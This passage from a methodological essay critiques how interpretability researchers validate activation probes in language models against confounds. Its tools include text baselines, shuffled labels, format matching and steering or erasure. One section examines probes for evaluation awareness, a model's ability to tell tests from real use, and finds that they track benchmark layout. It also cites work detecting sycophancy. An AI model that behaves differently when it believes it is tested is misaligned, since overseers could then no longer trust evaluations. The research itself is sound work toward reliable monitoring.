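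Neither linear erasure nor ordinary regression removes non-linear traces of a confound. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that non-linear predictors can still recover a concept after linear erasure. Rane and colleagues found that two non-linear classifiers could still sometimes detect sex or recruitment site after regression. These controls are therefore suitable for linear probes but not for larger ones, such as small transformers.

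### Adding the confound to the classifier

Giving a probe the log-probability alongside the activations doesn't control for it, as Snoek and colleagues explain. In ordinary regression, adding a variable controls for it when estimating the effects of the other predictors. But researchers judge a probe by its accuracy, which can rise because the added variable is informative. Inspecting the probe's weights doesn't solve the problem either, since a feature unrelated to the target can get a large weight by cancelling noise in another feature.

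It is more useful to compare the confound alone with the confound plus activations, as Li, Ma and Wang did with output measures and correctness probes. If adding activations improves the score, they may encode the target, or the confound may have been measured poorly. For example, a success rate from five attempts is only a rough measure of difficulty. If activations contain a second rough measure of difficulty, the two together will predict better than either alone, even if neither reflects truth.

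Some researchers test instead whether the same method can detect the confound. *Decomposing Cognitive Processes in the mPFC during Self-Thinking* decoded from activity in a frontal brain area whether people were thinking about themselves or someone else, with 63.14% accuracy. People took longer when thinking about themselves, so the study trained the same kind of classifier to separate slow from fast blocks of trials. Its accuracy was 51.71%, not significantly above chance. This check is less likely to be reassuring for a language model, because linear probes can usually detect likelihood and difficulty. But this doesn't show that a truth probe uses them.

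### Comparing the probe with the text

A text-only baseline is a classifier trained on the same labels as the probe but given only the words. Most studies count how often words and short phrases occur, give more weight to rare ones, and fit a logistic regression. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence about the model's internal information only if it beats both the text classifier and always guessing the most common label.

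An activation probe can be only slightly better than a classifier based on word counts. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), word counts detected sycophantic replies from Gemma-3-12B with AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.97, and the probe improved on these by 0.01 to 0.03. For Llama-3.1-8B, the improvement was 0.03 to 0.08. But when *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained both kinds of classifier on synthetic conversations and tested them on other datasets, the one based on word statistics did significantly worse than the probe.

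A probe looks better when it is compared with a weak baseline. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the same kind of word-count classifier detected toxic text with an AUROC of 0.836 after training on 500 examples and 0.904 after about 5,000. The baseline therefore needs to be trained on at least as many labels as the probe. Tsatsos also tried baselines with several inputs, including single words, word pairs, short character sequences and length alone, and compared the probe with the best baseline.

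Word counts don't capture even simple relationships, such as the similarity between "ache" and "pain". *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) used a stronger baseline, static word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to occur with. Averaged over each text without regard to word order, these vectors identified, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.88, which of twelve emotions a character felt, even though the stories' writers were told not to name the emotion. Removing the obvious keywords therefore doesn't rule out a lexical explanation.

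When researchers subtract a baseline from a probe's score, the baseline's own error also matters. Braun subtracted an estimate of how well a probe could do from surface differences alone. Across different random splits, this estimate varied 1.3 to 1.56 times as much as the null distribution used to test the result. Accounting for that variation raised the p-value of the only significant finding from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

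Text-only baselines control only partly for performance confounds, because difficulty, confidence and likelihood depend on the model and word counts don't fully capture them. Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes predicted difficulty better than the words did, so a probe that detected only difficulty could beat the baseline and pass this control. Failing to beat the baseline also proves little, because the words can express the target too.

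### Random labels

The oldest of these controls for language models was meant to answer a different question. Researchers worried that a powerful classifier could memorise its training labels, so that high accuracy would reveal more about the classifier than about the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, therefore gave each word a random label, the same one wherever the word appeared, and trained a second probe to predict it. They defined selectivity as

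$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{random}}.$$

Linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy, which is one reason to prefer them. Selectivity is an imperfect measure even for its original purpose. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels also depends on the activations, since it dropped substantially when the probes used a model with random weights.

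Many recent studies shuffle the training labels. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), this lowered accuracy from 0.69–0.91 to about 0.33, which is chance for three classes. The paper interprets the drop as a sign that the probe depends on meaningful labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, goes further and treats high selectivity as evidence that the activations encode the target property.

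That inference fails whenever there is a confound. A probe that detects only likelihood scores well on the real labels, because likelihood predicts them, and at chance on shuffled labels. It is therefore highly selective. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports a probe that identified ten emotions with 63.6% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 10.6% with shuffled labels, but a word-count baseline reached 54.6% on the same dataset. Shuffling tests for memorisation and for mistakes such as test examples leaking into the training set, but not for confounds.

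Comparing a probe with random directions also doesn't rule out a format confound. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) made this comparison for probes meant to detect evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. The probes separated prompts in the MASK benchmark from ordinary conversations with AUROCs of at least 0.7, while random directions scored about 0.5. A direction that detected the benchmark's format would also beat a random one.

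Shuffling labels can control for a confound if researchers shuffle only among examples that have the same value of the confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether activations taken from a model's written reasoning would help it answer directly. Success depended on where in the reasoning the activations came from, so the study shuffled labels only among activations from the same position. A control probe trained on these labels could still learn which positions help more often, but not which questions the activations help with. The real probes had a higher AUROC than the control probes in all 50 comparisons, by 0.284 on average for one model and 0.263 for the other. To control for likelihood, researchers could similarly shuffle labels only among statements with nearly equal log-probability.

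### The same question in another format

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested evaluation-awareness probes by changing the data instead of correcting the activations. Such probes are usually trained on benchmark questions and user conversations, which also differ in length and layout. Devbunova's benchmark questions, drawn from three standard tests, had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the user prompts. She divided the questions into 30 bins by length and drew the same number of user prompts for each bin, which gave 1,076 prompts of each kind with similar lengths.

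A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still separated the two sets almost perfectly when their lengths were matched. Devbunova then had another model rewrite user prompts as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems without changing the content. The probe classified 94.5% of these as evaluation. It classified almost none as evaluation when she had the prompts rewritten in an academic tone without the benchmark layout. The result was therefore due to layout rather than length or formality.

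She trained a second probe on all four combinations of source and format, using opening lines from a dialogue dataset as casual evaluation prompts. The table gives the share of prompts each probe classified as evaluation.

| Prompts | Trained on the usual two sets | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual evaluation prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User prompts | 0.0% | 0.0% |
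| User prompts in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Rewriting can introduce new confounds. Some of the first rewrites included an answer, and the original probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation. After Devbunova removed the answers, the figure was 94% to 95%. Without this correction, the probe's dependence on layout would have looked weaker than it was.

The experiment shows that the usual probe relies on layout, but the second probe's success is harder to interpret. Devbunova concludes that it learned the evaluation context, but it may instead have learned to recognise the single collection of user conversations that supplied all the deployment prompts and none of the evaluation prompts. Its score of 100% on opening lines from dialogues fits this explanation better, because such lines give a model little reason to think it is being tested. Both probes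 also classified every prompt from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as deployment.

The labels are also questionable. A user's query written as a four-option quiz looks like a test, and a model that recognised tests might reasonably treat it as one. Format is then part of the evidence about whether the model is being tested, and a probe that ignored format completely would not detect what the model can know about its situation.

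### A protocol for one probe

The following protocol uses a truth probe trained on statements as its example. The tests that take the least effort come first, and each result supports only a limited claim.

1. **Score each confound by itself.** Compute the AUROC of log-probability, confidence and difficulty within every training and test set. A variable that scores near 0.5 in a set can't explain the probe's success there on its own. Any other variable remains a possible explanation.

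2. **Shuffle the labels and train again.** A score near 0.5 suggests that the training and test data are properly separated. A higher score means there is an error to fix before going on. Neither result shows what the probe detects.

3. **Train the text-only baselines.** Use the same labels and splits, and include static word vectors. If the probe does better, it uses something these baselines miss, which could still be difficulty. If it doesn't, it may be a useful classifier, but its score is no evidence about the model's internal processing.

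4. **Test the unchanged probe with the confound reversed.** For likelihood, use unlikely truths and likely falsehoods. A score well below 0.5 shows that the probe relies on likelihood or something that reverses with it, so it shouldn't be called a truth probe. A score well above 0.5 shows that the probe doesn't rely mainly on likelihood.

5. **Train and test a new probe on matched data.** For correctness probes, compare right and wrong answers to the same question. Repeat the matching with different random draws, and train another probe on an unmatched sample of the same size. If the matched probe scores above 0.5, the activations contain information about the label beyond the matched variables. If only the unmatched probe does, the matched variables or a part of truth that accompanies them produced the original score. If both fail, there may be too little data.

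6. **If matching is impossible, shuffle within narrow bands or use regression.** Estimate any regression from the training data alone, report how strongly the confound correlates with truth, and check that a new probe can no longer detect the confound. If the truth signal survives, it supports the same claim as success in step 5, though only for linear probes. If it disappears and the correlation is high, the test is inconclusive.

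7. **Change the format and the source separately.** Test the unchanged probe on the same statements in a new layout, then on statements from a new collection. Success extends the claim to those formats and sources. Failure on one of them identifies a condition under which nobody should rely on the probe.

8. **Repeat the matched test with a different design.** As in triangulation, the second design should have different confounds from the first. For example, one could match plain and negated statements on likelihood, and the other could compare answers to the same question. If a single unchanged probe succeeds in both, it is reasonable to call it a truth probe for the kinds of statement tested. If each design needs its own probe, the activations contain information about truth in both settings, but there is no evidence yet of a direction that they share.

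## Can steering or erasing a direction show what it represents?

A probe can detect something that the model never uses. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers edit the activations while the model is running. For example, they add a truth probe's direction to see whether the answers become more truthful, or remove it to see whether they become less so. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes a successful probe together with successful steering as a strictly stronger test than either alone. Success on both is stronger evidence that the model uses something along that direction, but it could still be confidence rather than truth.

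### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists often make a similar inference without any intervention. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) calls it the decoder's dictum: if a classifier can decode information from a pattern of brain activity, that is strong evidence that the pattern represents the information. The reasoning is that a brain area's code is useful only if other areas can decode it. Those areas probably do so by computing weighted sums of many cells' activity, as a linear classifier does, so they should be able to decode whatever the classifier can.

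Ritchie and colleagues reply that a linear classifier will use any weighted sum that separates the conditions, whether or not the brain computes that sum. In one study of brain scans, a classifier identified the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex but only 65% from area V5, which is specialised for motion. Decoding can also fail where a representation exists. Scans of some face areas in monkeys did not reveal whose face the animal was seeing, although single-cell recordings show that cells there strongly represent identity. *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* notes that a powerful decoder could probably classify images from retinal activity, even though classifying images isn't the retina's main purpose.

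Ritchie and colleagues suggest that studies linking the layout of brain activity to behaviour provide better evidence. In some of these, people categorised an object faster when its activity pattern lay further from the classifier's boundary. But a classifier that detected only how easy the object was to recognise would give the same result. Reaction time also accounted for the rule decoding in Todd and colleagues' study, so this proposal doesn't remove the performance confound.

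### Two ways to edit an activation

Steering adds a multiple of the probe's direction to the activation. If $v$ is that direction scaled to length 1, $\bar{r}$ the average length of the activations and $\alpha$ the chosen strength, the edited activation is

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{r}\,v.$$

Erasure subtracts whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

$$h' = h - (v^\top h)\,v.$$

Erasing the direction makes the probe give every input the same score. After steering or erasing, the model continues its computation from the edited activation, and researchers look at its answers.

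Steering and erasure both need a comparison with random directions, because any large enough change to an activation can spoil an answer. For steering, the random vector should have the same length as the probe's. Erasure is harder to match because erasing a random direction changes very little. In a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers, it typically removes a component about 1/64 as long as the activation. Erasing a direction computed from real data may remove much more. A fairer control would erase directions that make up as much of the activation as the probe's does.

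### Pushing a model towards the right answer

Miglani and colleagues steered DiffuCoder, the diffusion model in which their probe could rank passing programs above failing ones. The pass rate was 0.433 without steering, 0.388 when they pushed the activations towards "correct", 0.298 when they pushed towards "incorrect", and 0.429 on average for ten random directions. Pushing towards "incorrect" lowered the pass rate far more than random pushes did, so the direction clearly affects the code, but pushing towards "correct" didn't improve it.

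A smaller experiment on 30 tasks also counted how many programs compiled, meaning the code was at least well formed. One more direction was trained to make the text of reference solutions more likely.

| Push | Programs that pass | Programs that compile | Passing share of those that compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 26 | 58% |
| Towards "correct" | 14 | 24 | 58% |
| Towards "incorrect" | 5 | 16 | 31% |
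| Random | 15 | 22 | 68% |
| Random, reversed | 14 | 24 | 58% |
| Towards reference solutions | 5 | 9 | 56% |

The compile counts suggest that the push towards "incorrect" and the push towards reference solutions do different kinds of damage, although they look equally harmful when only passing programs are counted. The push towards reference solutions mostly produced malformed code, and the programs that still compiled passed about as often as usual. The push towards "incorrect" also seems to have made well-formed programs fail. There were only 16 such programs, so this could be chance, but it shows that checking one side effect can reveal differences that the pass count misses.

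Roy and colleagues tried to correct wrong answers to trivia questions in seven models. They added the probe's direction at the end of the prompt, at six strengths between −3 and +3 standard deviations. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength. They suggest that the direction may accompany errors without causing them, or that editing one layer at one position may be too crude.

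The rate was still exactly zero when they sampled answers instead of always taking the most likely token. Their best model answers 64% of the questions correctly, so sampling alone should turn a few wrong answers into right ones. A rate of zero suggests the edit may have damaged the answers in general, and they report no random-direction control that could rule this out.

### Erasing an error direction

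Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually gets right. If at least six of ten sampled attempts at a question were correct, Liu labelled the long wrong attempts "overthinking". A probe distinguished these errors from others moderately well. Liu then took the difference between the average activations for overthinking errors and for correct answers, and erased that direction at layer 16.

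Erasing the direction lowered accuracy on 1,273 questions by 3.6 percentage points, with 177 answers going from right to wrong and 131 from wrong to right. On a subset of 300 questions, erasing it lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, while erasing ten random directions raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average and lowered it by 2.0 at worst. Liu suggests that the error signal may share a direction with computation the model needs for medical questions, or that the direction itself may be necessary for correct reasoning.

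The random directions probably removed less of the activation than the error direction did, so part of the difference may reflect the size of the edit. The effect is also small compared with the noise, since the unedited model's accuracy varied from 64.0% to 67.4% between runs. Even if the effect is real, it does not show that the direction represents overthinking, because by Liu's measure 88% of the direction coincides with one shared by all the types of error in the study.

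Similarly, steering did not reliably improve accuracy in any of 29 settings, and pushing every answer along the shared direction, away from errors, lowered it by 12.1 points. In the runs that Liu examined in detail, steering changed 38% to 56% of answers, and they shifted towards a single option, which received between 33% and 52% of them.

### A mixed direction can steer answers too

The earlier example with two coordinates shows why successful steering doesn't remove a confound. Scaled to length 1, the probe's direction there is $(1, 2)/\sqrt{5}$. Keep the same gaps and noise, but centre the data on zero, so that true statements average $(0.5, 1)$ and false ones $(-0.5, -1)$. Now suppose that the model calls a statement true whenever $w^\top h$ is above zero, where $w$ describes what its answer depends on. A push of length $s$ gives

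$$w^\top(h + s v) = w^\top h + s\,w^\top v.$$

If the answer depends only on truth, $w$ is $(1, 0)$ and the push adds $0.45s$. If it depends only on confidence, $w$ is $(0, 1)$ and the push adds $0.89s$. The table compares the effects of a push of length 1 and of erasing the direction.

| The answer depends on | False statements called true | The same, after the push | Accuracy | Accuracy after the push | Accuracy after erasure |
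|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth only | 31% | 48% | 69% | 67% | 50% |
| Confidence only | 16% | 46% | 84% | 76% | 50% |

Steering works in both models, but better in the one that ignores truth. Erasure reduces both to chance accuracy, because the averages for true and false statements differ only along the erased direction. A researcher could not tell from either result which model had produced it.

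The push also adds the same amount to every statement, so it moves the criterion and leaves sensitivity (d′) unchanged, much as a fine for false alarms does. A real model's later layers aren't linear, so steering could change sensitivity too, but Liu's drift towards one option looks like a shift in criterion.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. They then broke down Bürger and colleagues' truth probe into features using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a list of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and separately by how strongly each affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". Their main result was that only 2 features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

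Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. In one test on 800 statements, 86 answers went from "True" to "False" and only 4 went the other way, and the answers did not become more accurate. Tiwari and colleagues explain this shift by saying that removing a truth signal takes away evidence for "True". But removing a preference for the word "True" would produce the same pattern, and they had selected these features for their effect on that preference. The experiment does show that the parts of a direction that the probe weights most heavily can differ from the parts that affect the answer.

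The part of a direction that affects the answer could realistically be confidence. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) built a direction from a model's activations when it stated high or low confidence about the same question. Steering Llama-3.1-8B along this direction moved its average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45% to values between 18% and 86%. When the model solved the problem in the same reply, stronger steering also made its answers less accurate. A probe that had accidentally picked up this direction would therefore pass a test of whether steering along it affects accuracy.

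In *Nudgeability* (2026), even inserting one sentence of confidence or doubt into a model's reasoning changed how often the model answered directly instead of using a tool, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. The changes were only 2 points better targeted than if they had fallen on randomly chosen problems.

### What a failed intervention leaves open

A probe can detect a property in the activations even if intervening on the probe's direction isn't useful. Miglani and colleagues point out that one failing program may need a different loop condition and another a different algorithm. Both are labeled "incorrect", but the same steering edit can't make both repairs. Later layers may also compensate for the edit.

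Editing the text can also remove what a probe detects without fully correcting the model's answers. When Goel and colleagues removed the wrong value they had planted in an arithmetic problem, the share of problems their probe flagged fell from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy did not improve by a similar amount. The probe was detecting the planted error, but the model's wrong answers evidently had other causes too.

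A null result is easier to interpret if the same method can change something else. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), which tried to steer how empathetic a model's replies were, accepts a null result only when a positive control has worked. Liu used refusal as the positive control. With a refusal direction, the same code raised refusals from 4 to as many as 9 in 50 borderline requests. This shows the edits affected the model, although refusing is much simpler than reasoning correctly about a medical case.

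The result also depends on the type of edit. Liu used the same labels to train a small network that chose a different edit for each activation, and it raised accuracy by 2.8 points, so the failure of a fixed edit didn't show that the activations lacked useful information. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), single probe directions changed a model's type of reasoning behaviour no more than random directions did across 11,556 generations. The paper leaves open whether richer interventions would work.

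### Measuring what else changed

To learn what a direction represents, researchers have to measure how editing it affects the properties named by rival explanations, as well as the target property. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) propose two measures. An edit is complete if it fully changes the target property, and selective if it leaves other properties alone. They judge both with separate validation probes, trained on data in which the properties are statistically independent. Otherwise a validation probe for one property might partly detect another, and the check would have the same confound as the original probe.

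Their test case was grammar in the language model BERT. After "the boy with the keys", the verb should agree with "boy", so they edited whether the subject was singular or plural and checked whether the representation of "keys" changed too. No method was reliable in every layer. Methods that erase a property were much less reliable than methods that replace one value with another. This is a reason to put less trust in a result like Liu's 3.6 points than in a successful change from "false" to "true".

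For a truth probe, the output itself can provide many of the checks. Researchers could push the activations towards "true", ask the model about each statement in several ways, and compare the changes:

| What changes after the push | What the direction probably affects |
|---|---|
| "Yes" becomes more common for "Is this true?" and less common for "Is this false?" | The model's judgement of truth |
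| "Yes" becomes more common for both questions | A preference for agreeing, or for the word |
| Confidence rises whether the verdict is "true" or "false" | Confidence |
| Refusals change, but accuracy on the remaining answers does not | Willingness to answer |
| The unedited model finds the new text much less probable | Fluency, or general damage |

Stated confidence can also rise because the model believes a statement more strongly. The two explanations lead to different predictions for statements that the model judges false. Steering towards belief should make the model less sure that these statements are false, at least until it starts judging them true, whereas steering towards confidence should make it more sure that they are false.

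Researchers could also split the probe's direction. If $c$ is a confidence direction of length 1, the rest of the probe's direction is

$$v_{\text{rest}} = v - (v^\top c)\,c.$$

In the two-coordinate example, pushing along $v_{\text{rest}}$ changes the answers of the model that uses truth and has no effect on the one that uses confidence. Pushing along $c$ does the reverse. In real models, the relationship between directions can change with the prompt. Miao and Ungar found that the confidence and accuracy directions had a cosine of up to +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem in the same reply. Researchers would therefore have to estimate $c$ with the same kind of prompt they use for steering.
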